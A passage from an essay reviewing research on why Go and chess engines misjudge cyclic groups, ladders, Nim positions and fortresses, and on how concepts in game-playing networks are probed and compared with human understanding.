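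The variety of ring positions in training may matter as well as their number. If one game in a thousand had contained a doubtful ring, the upper limit of Wu's estimate, KataGo's first 57 million games would have included 57,000 of them. That is about as many as the tens of thousands of games it later started from ring positions. Natural rings may be much rarer than that, but KataGo may also learn more from each prepared game, because the prepared positions vary the features that decide whether the ring lives.

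One participant in the discussion argued that network design and self-play could both be at fault. In their hypothetical example, a network cannot recognise rings in general. An adversary beats it with a ring in the top left corner, and the network learns to avoid rings there. When the adversary moves to the top right, the network adapts again but forgets the first lesson, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

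In the nine rounds of attack and defence, by contrast, the engine's training data still included games from every previous round, and it did not forget how to beat the earlier adversaries. Scarce data best explains why KataGo misjudged rings at the start, but not why the network learned so narrowly once it had examples. The better results of Ju and colleagues' mixed network suggest that the network's design may matter more for this narrow learning.

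### Ladders

Go engines have a similar weakness with ladders, often the first tactic that beginners learn. One player threatens to capture a stone, and the other has only one way to extend it. The attacker then has only one way to renew the threat, and the same situation recurs one point further along a diagonal. If the chase reaches the edge of the board or more of the attacker's stones, the attacker captures the whole chain. If it reaches one of the defender's stones, the defender escapes and usually leaves the attacker with a ruined position.

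A person can read a ladder by following the diagonal across the board, because neither player has any real choice. The result may depend on a single stone dozens of moves away. Wang and colleagues report that many engines misjudge ladders, especially early in training, and sometimes even with thousands of visits per move. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by writing a separate program that reads ladders and passes the answer to the network as an input.

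Ladders come up regularly in ordinary games, so a lack of relevant positions explains errors on ladders less convincingly than errors on rings. Judging either correctly depends on connecting information from distant parts of the board. Ju and colleagues found that their mixed network, which did better on rings, also recognised 80% of ladders in a collection of human games, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

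A hand-made input works well for ladders because a short program can read them exactly. A program that detects rings would be easy to write, but one that decides whether a ring will survive would be harder, since survival depends on the surrounding groups. Programmers also have to know about a weakness before they can write an input for it. Wu knew several years before the attack that engines misjudged rings, but Wang and colleagues say it was not known that anyone could exploit this consistently.

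### Nim, where the right rule is known

Nobody has a complete rule for judging positions in Go or chess, which makes it hard to say exactly what a network has failed to learn. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, avoided this difficulty by training an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

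To find the winning move, write the size of each heap in binary. These are the heaps at the start of their five-heap game:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of ones, and winning otherwise. Here the first and last columns each contain an odd number of ones. Taking the whole heap of nine makes both counts even and wins. Whether a count is odd or even is called its parity, and the row that records each column's parity is the nim-sum.

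The program learned this opening position well, and its policy gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. It did badly when the heap of seven was down to five counters. The winning move is then to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The search tried the winning move only about nine times in more than four million simulations.

Zhou and Riis also measured how often the value network correctly identified which player was winning. Its accuracy reached 90% with five heaps, just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. But a program that always answered "win" would also be right in 90% of the five-heap positions, because whatever the sizes of the four smaller heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the largest heap makes the position a loss for the player to move.

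The program still improved at beating its earlier versions, although with seven heaps this progress eventually stalled. Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion and an expert. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an expert finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion can steer the game towards familiar positions.

One possible explanation for the failure is the way networks learn. In Go or chess, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning, so a network can begin with rough patterns and refine them. In Nim, hiding a single heap can remove all information about who is winning. Self-play makes learning harder, because weak players early in training often lose from winning positions, which are then labelled as lost.

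Two control experiments on five-heap Nim tested this explanation. In one, tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position replaced the network. After the same training, the tables' policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, but their values were no better. In the other, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, and the network learned to play well within ten rounds of training. This second result is weaker evidence because the best strategy in that version is always to take one counter, which is much simpler in every respect than computing the nim-sum.

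Riis (2024) proves in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a restricted type of network with a fixed number of layers can't compute parity on boards of every size, however well it is trained. The proof requires the network's weights and thresholds to come from a fixed, limited range. Ordinary networks don't meet this requirement, so the proof doesn't show that KataGo's network has the same limit.

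He also describes ways around the problem, such as showing the network the previous position as well. If the opponent has just moved from a losing position, where every column was even, only the heap that changed can have made any column odd, so the network can find the reply by comparing that heap before and after the move. In an experiment with 20 heaps and a million training examples, a network that received both positions learned to do this, while one that received only the current position mostly failed.

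Another solution is to go through the heaps one at a time and update a running nim-sum. Each step is simple, but the number of steps grows with the number of heaps. Riis worked this out only in theory. A similar approach might suit rings, since a network that went round a group step by step and recorded where it had been could count each liberty only once.

Nim is only a partial analogy for Go. Every Nim position depends on parity, so scarce data can't explain why networks fail at Nim, though it may explain why they misjudge cyclic groups. Changing a Nim position by one counter also often reverses its evaluation, which moving one stone rarely does in Go.

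Zhou and Riis also built a chess pawn endgame that works like a small game of Nim, and tested Leela Chess Zero on it. Leela's policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value estimates were higher for the winning move, however, and the search corrected the choice after a few positions. Leela's network had trained far longer than the Nim program, and the parity problem was tiny.

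### Reading concepts from a chess network

Fortresses may be difficult for more than one reason. Stockfish's search usually can't reach the fifty-move limit, and AlphaZero's network improved greatly once its self-play games started from fortress positions. Neither fact shows whether or how a network represents the idea that a position can't be broken down.

Researchers often look for concepts in a network by training a probe, a small model that predicts from one layer's activations whether a position shows a certain concept. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations, and a high total indicates that the concept is present. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used probes on a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. It was trained on games annotated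 by Stockfish, not on self-play.

They probed for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). Their best probes recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would achieve roughly 50%. They conclude that the network starts with concepts like those people use and moves towards "alien" ones as it chooses a move.

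Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, making memorised openings useless. The best probe's accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They describe the general drop as 10–20% and attribute it to memorised patterns, but the best probe's accuracy on the six concepts fell by only about 4 to 11 percentage points.

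The decline in the deep layers may be due more to the probes than to the network. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson tested this with a network that compressed a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstructed it almost perfectly. As training went on, a simple linear probe became worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The information was still there, because the network could restore the queen to the board, and a more complex probe could still find it.

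Lomasov and colleagues tried a more complex probe, but it performed worse than the simple ones, even on ordinary chess positions. It probably had too little data. They used only some of the 1,500 positions in their main collection, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson trained their probes on a million.

A successful probe can also mislead, because a network may contain information that it hardly uses. Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's network without positions in which only one player had a pair of bishops, and did the same for pairs of knights. The first change lowered the engine's rating by 21.7 Elo points and the second by 10.0, although probes had detected the two concepts in the normal network with nearly identical accuracy. Across six concepts, a concept's importance had a correlation of 0.69 with a linear probe's accuracy. It correlated more strongly, at 0.92, with the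 drop in a complex probe's accuracy after they removed the concept from training.

These concepts do not include fortresses. Even if a probe could detect fortresses in Leela's network, that would not show that the network uses this information to evaluate positions.

### Correct moves that later layers reject

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela without training probes. They switched off the contributions of every layer after a chosen point and used the network's usual policy output to turn what remained into a move. Repeating this for each of the 15 layers shows which move the network would have chosen at each stage.

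Playing strength rose almost steadily with depth. In a tournament between these partial networks, the rating climbed from 354 for the input alone to 2264 for the full network, and the last three layers accounted for 60% of the gain. The preferred moves changed much less smoothly. On a set of 10,000 puzzles, the network often preferred the correct move at one layer and a different move at a later one. Sometimes it never returned to the correct move, so the full network failed puzzles that an earlier layer had solved.

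A puzzle counts as solved along the way if any of the 15 layers has the right move, which gives the network 15 attempts, and a weak player who kept changing moves would also get some right by chance. A correct move in an earlier layer is therefore weak evidence of ability that Leela's final move doesn't show. The later layers may have replaced a move that was right by luck, and on average they made the network much stronger. Sandmann and colleagues also warn that the uneven path may be specific to this type of transformer.

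The puzzles test tactics, and the method reads out moves but not evaluations. In a finished fortress, where many moves are equally good, the method would reveal little. Finding out whether an early layer rates a fortress as a draw before later layers change the evaluation to a win would require applying the method to Leela's value output.

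## What the failures say about engine and human thinking

Researchers draw different conclusions from these failures. Some think the engines lack a concept that people have, while others think the engines were trained on too few positions of the right kind. Roger Penrose believes that no computer can have human understanding. One can also accept that the failures are real but consider them unimportant, since Stockfish still beats every human player.

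### A concept that amateurs learn easily

Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go engines "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs easily learn, the cyclic shape. Their best evidence is that engines trained against some cyclic shapes still lost to others that people find about as easy to defend.

The wording is too strong, because the networks clearly respond to the shape. The vision transformer, for example, evaluated a position correctly after Tseng's team broke the ring by swapping one stone. The network may detect the ring and wrongly classify it as safe, or an ordinary calculation, such as counting liberties, may go wrong whenever stones form a loop.

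People may not need a concept of a ring. A beginner who has never heard of cyclic groups can count a ring's liberties like those of any other group. One commenter on the research gave the example of a capturing race between groups with 23 and 22 liberties. A player who has counted them knows that the group with 23 will win and doesn't need to read out more than forty moves. KataGo seems to have learned a less general rule, which agrees with the human one in nearly all normal games but not on rings.

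### Too little practice on such positions

Zahavy and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's failures on chess puzzles to unfamiliar positions and poor exploration, and they see "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in solving the puzzles. Their best evidence is that AlphaZero learned to solve nearly all of the Penrose set when it was retrained with the same learning method, so the method had not made these positions impossible to solve.

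Unfamiliarity alone does not explain why engines misjudge Penrose's position, since people had not practised on positions like it either, and they quickly see that it is a draw.

Whether a position is unfamiliar depends on how a player groups positions. A person sees a large ring as another ring, but it may be new to an engine that has practised on small ones. Unfamiliarity and the lack of a general concept are therefore compatible explanations, since a general concept helps make a new position familiar. AlphaZero's practice gave it little of this generality, as shown by its poor results on a family of positions unlike those it had practised.

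Zahavy and colleagues suggest that people cope with new problems by considering several good solutions and dropping ones that worked before, whereas AlphaZero settles on a single way of playing. They therefore trained a diverse team, but it solved few extra fortresses, so variety seems a poor explanation of how people handle blocked positions. In Penrose's position, the blocked pieces and the colour of the bishops' squares determine all of Black's future moves at once, so a player does not need to consider several solutions.

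### Penrose's argument about the mind

Penrose has argued since *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding is not a computation. His main argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the system cannot prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician who trusts the system can still see that the statement is true. If so, no such system captures everything the mathematician understands, and neither does any computer program, since a program also follows mechanical rules.

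The usual reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can normally prove this conditional too. To go further, mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent as a whole, and they make mistakes.

A chess position cannot strengthen Penrose's argument, because chess has finitely many positions. A program with enough time and memory could work out the correct result of every one, even on a larger board. Solving Penrose's own position would take very little time or memory, because few arrangements of its pieces can arise.

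The retrained AlphaZero is some evidence against a supporter's possible reply that a program might calculate the draw without understanding it. Its network evaluated Penrose's position correctly before any search, which Zahavy and colleagues describe as understanding. However, it had practised on that position, so it may have learned the result without learning a general reason for it. A better example is a network closely related to Leela's, which recognised a fortress from one of Leela's games as a likely draw without any search. That judgement took a single pass through the network, which is an ordinary computation.

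The pattern of failures also fits Penrose's view badly. Fritz missed the draw with three bishops and found it with one, although a person would give the same reason for the draw in both cases. This suggests that Fritz used a different method, not that computers can't use the human one. A programmer could write the human method as a short list of checks.

### Winning without the concept

A concept can help thinkers who have limited time. People need the idea of a fortress because they cannot examine hundreds of millions of positions a second. Stockfish can, and its record suggests that it plays almost as well without the idea as it would with it. If fortress code would add only a fraction of an Elo point, Stockfish's developers have little reason to care that it chooses moves differently from a person.

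In Go, this argument fails once the opponent knows the weakness and can create the rare positions on purpose, as Pelrine did.

It holds up better in chess, where a fortress normally gets the weaker side only a draw. Zahavy and colleagues mention that Hikaru Nakamura, who beat Rybka in 2008 by closing the position, more recently used similar tactics to draw against an engine called Mittens. A person can win this way only if the engine overreaches, as Rybka did.

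But players also use engines for advice, and then a wrong evaluation matters even when the engine's own moves would hold the game. In the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik followed a prepared line that an engine had rated as winning for him. His opponent, Peter Leko, had a mating attack that appeared only with deeper calculation. Zahavy and colleagues, who recount the story, add that modern engines solve this position easily. A player who relied on Stockfish's evaluation of a fortress could still be misled just as badly.

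Stockfish's results show that an engine can win without the concept of a fortress, but not that Stockfish has the concept or that its evaluation is better than a person's whenever the two disagree.

### Moves, evaluations and variations

Grasping a concept can mean that an engine finds the right move, evaluates the position correctly, or does both when the position varies. Engines' results on these tests differ between cyclic groups and fortresses.

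| | Cyclic groups | Fortresses |
|---|---|---|
| Right move | KataGo often plays elsewhere until the ring is lost | Engines usually hold a finished fortress, but may allow or enter one by mistake |
| Right evaluation | KataGo often rates a doomed ring as safe until just before its capture | Stockfish often scores a draw as a win, while Leela sometimes recognises it |
| Both, when the position varies | Defended engines handle many rings they practised on and lose to others | AlphaZero solved 51 of 53 practised positions, but 2 of 17 in a family it had not practised |

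A wrong evaluation does more damage in Go than in a finished chess fortress, because an engine that evaluates its cyclic group as safe has no reason to defend it. A test based only on an engine's moves will therefore catch the error with cyclic groups but miss many errors with fortresses.

Hedinn Steingrimsson found two kinds of failure when he tested Leela on altered fortresses. According to Zahavy and colleagues, Leela often missed the solution because it hadn't explored that line enough. It did better when he considered several of its top moves and guided it through the stages of a position. In other cases, it found the solution but still misjudged the position.

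A player can judge a ring by applying the usual rules about liberties and eyes. KataGo judges most groups very well, so its error with rings looks like a flaw in a concept it largely has. Recognising a fortress requires concluding that no possible line of play lets the attacker make progress. Apart from the drawing rules, Stockfish's search has no direct way to reach that conclusion. The claim that an engine lacks a concept therefore fits Stockfish and fortresses better than KataGo and rings, although Tseng and colleagues made it about rings.

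### Separating what an engine knows from what it does

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against inferring too much from a strange mistake. He uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. An English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

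Psychologists use the same distinction to compare different minds. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall. But in a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they do seem to expect it to fall, and poor control of their hands probably hid what they knew. In the opposite case, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky because chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the underlying ability.

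Firestone mainly discusses image recognition, but a similar distinction applies to the attacks on KataGo. The pass attack exposed a lapse in performance, since KataGo could identify the stones it could capture and erred only by passing too early. The errors with rings persisted despite more search, practice games and a different kind of network, so they probably reflect what the engines have learned.

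The distinction between competence and performance is harder to apply to an engine that searches. Linguists often define competence by ignoring limits on memory and attention. By that definition, Stockfish's competence is perfect and all its errors are lapses in performance, because it would score every chess position correctly if it had unlimited time and memory and took no shortcuts in its search. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which draws on Firestone, defines competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability, a more useful definition for engines. By that standard, Leela's network showed some competence when it recognised, without search, a fortress that Stockfish misjudged.

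### Is the comparison fair?

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can place human-like limits on the machine, place machine-like limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The Go and chess studies mostly made no such comparisons, because they rarely tested people.

Human players are taught these concepts, unlike the engines. Endgame books have taught the fortress in the corner for centuries, and Go players pass on the idea of the two-headed dragon. KataGo and AlphaZero learned from the results of games and from their own searches. A fairer test would show a large ring, without explanation, to beginners whose games had never included one, and ask them which side would survive. If many of them failed, teaching would explain part of the difference between people and engines.

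Researchers can also overrate the people they compare machines with. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes this bias, which Buckner named "anthropofabulation" in 2013, as scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, when László Hazai offered his queen in 1970, Arshak Petrosian took it and allowed a fortress. Every leading engine of 2012 made the same mistake. Anyone who says that people understand this position and engines do not is comparing the engines with people who already know how the game ended.

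The test for human robustness that Tseng and colleagues propose has a smaller bias of the same kind, because asking a person to take over from the engine hints that something is wrong. The hint probably matters little with rings, because KataGo also failed when researchers chose the moment and let it search far longer than usual. Games on the KGS server give some further evidence, because ordinary amateurs beat the cyclic adversary there without such a hint, and few of its opponents can have studied its games.

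The attack's setup also favors people in a comparison with KataGo. The adversary played about a million training games against versions of KataGo that never learned from their losses. No person would play that many games, and anyone who lost a large ring of stones would be more careful the next time. A person who could not form new memories might also be easy to exploit.

This objection applies to how often KataGo loses, but much less to what it misjudges. An amateur can see the danger in the final positions without having played any of those games. People also found fortresses without playing a million games, by composing them or noticing them in play.

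### Looking for human blind spots

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried something similar on people. They used neural networks that model how people make choices to build adversaries for particular tasks, each meant to steer people towards behaviour the researchers had chosen. Like a frozen victim, such a model lets an adversary practise as often as necessary before facing a real person.

An adversarial program succeeded against people in all three tasks tested, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response, and making a social decision. People therefore also have weaknesses that a program can learn to exploit.

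These tasks are very different from expert play. The results do not show that a program could learn on its own to make a Go professional lose a won game. They also do not show that people would keep making the same mistakes after someone explained them, which would be the closest parallel to KataGo's failure to generalise from its training on rings.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that slight changes researchers made to images to fool neural networks also swayed people's judgement of what the images showed, but far less than they swayed the networks. People therefore share some of the networks' sensitivities, which is one reason not to assume that human judgement is free of such errors just because nobody notices them.

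Researchers could run a comparable experiment in chess. Zahavy and colleagues mention Maia, a chess program that imitates human players at different levels. Researchers could train an adversary against Maia and then try its traps on people of the same strength. If the traps worked, they could explain the mistake to the players and try a variation. That would test whether the players can apply what they learned to a new position, an ability in which people seem furthest ahead of KataGo.

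### Concepts that AlphaZero had and grandmasters lacked

Engines must also have knowledge that people lack, since they win. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract some of it and teach it to grandmasters. The paper divides knowledge into what people and machines share, what only people know and what only machines know. The study looked for knowledge that only machines have, whereas the concepts of rings and fortresses are largely known only to people.

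The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights *v* that can be applied to one layer of AlphaZero's network. If *z* stands for the layer's activations in some position, a higher weighted sum *v* · *z* means that the concept is more strongly present. To find such weights without naming a concept first, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then solved

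$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every } t \le T$$

where *z*<sup>+</sup> comes from the preferred line, *z*<sup>−</sup> from the worse one, and *t* counts the moves up to a depth *T*. The constraint looks for something that is more present at every step of the better plan. Minimising the total size of the weights leaves most of them at zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

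They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. Then they applied two filters:

- A concept had to be teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's examples, trained on some examples and took a test on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
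- A concept had to be new. The researchers kept it only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its weights better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, but was never told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

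| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreated to e3. The detour matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weak enough. If the pawn hadn't moved there, White would be lost. Players know each idea separately, but Schut and colleagues thought combining them was new.

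The study is a proof of concept, as its authors acknowledge. It had only four participants and no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to look for odd moves. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, but the published counts seem to imply an error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, which would make the gain less certain. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the study measured how well grandmasters learned to predict a stronger player.

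Even so, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the new puzzles on a concept after studying it, which complicates the idea that people generalise easily and engines do not. They had seen only four examples of each concept, with no explanation in words, whereas KataGo had thousands of practice games on rings. But the grandmasters' partial success looks more like KataGo's experience with rings than like that of a beginner who hears the rule for defending one.

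### What "alien" can mean

Calling an engine's thinking alien might mean that it makes different errors from humans. The evidence for this is strong, since KataGo loses cyclic groups that an amateur would save, and grandmasters overlook plans that AlphaZero finds. But humans and engines share some errors, as Petrosian's capture of the queen shows.

The failures might also mean that engines represent the game differently from humans, but the evidence is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts became harder to detect in the later layers of another chess network, but their detection method may explain part of that decline.

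Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions that AlphaZero's activations covered in positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. At one late layer, the counts were 8,269 and 7,857. The researchers take the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain ideas that human games lack. But both figures come from AlphaZero's network, so they can't show how a grandmaster's mind represents a position. Schut and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. People can learn from such a difference in priorities.

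The third possibility is that engines learn differently from people. KataGo needs far more examples of rings than people do and generalises less from them. Self-play may cause much of this gap. When Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of a concept, 50 passes through a small set brought it to a level that self-play would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach. A network can learn an idea fairly quickly when a teacher that has already learned it chooses the examples and supplies the moves.

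KataGo's developers supplied starting positions with cyclic groups for its training, but the moves came from its own search, which often misjudged those groups. Strong Go players could supply the correct moves instead. If KataGo then learned to defend cyclic groups it had not practised on, its slow progress would seem to be due more to its training than to a limit on what its network can learn.
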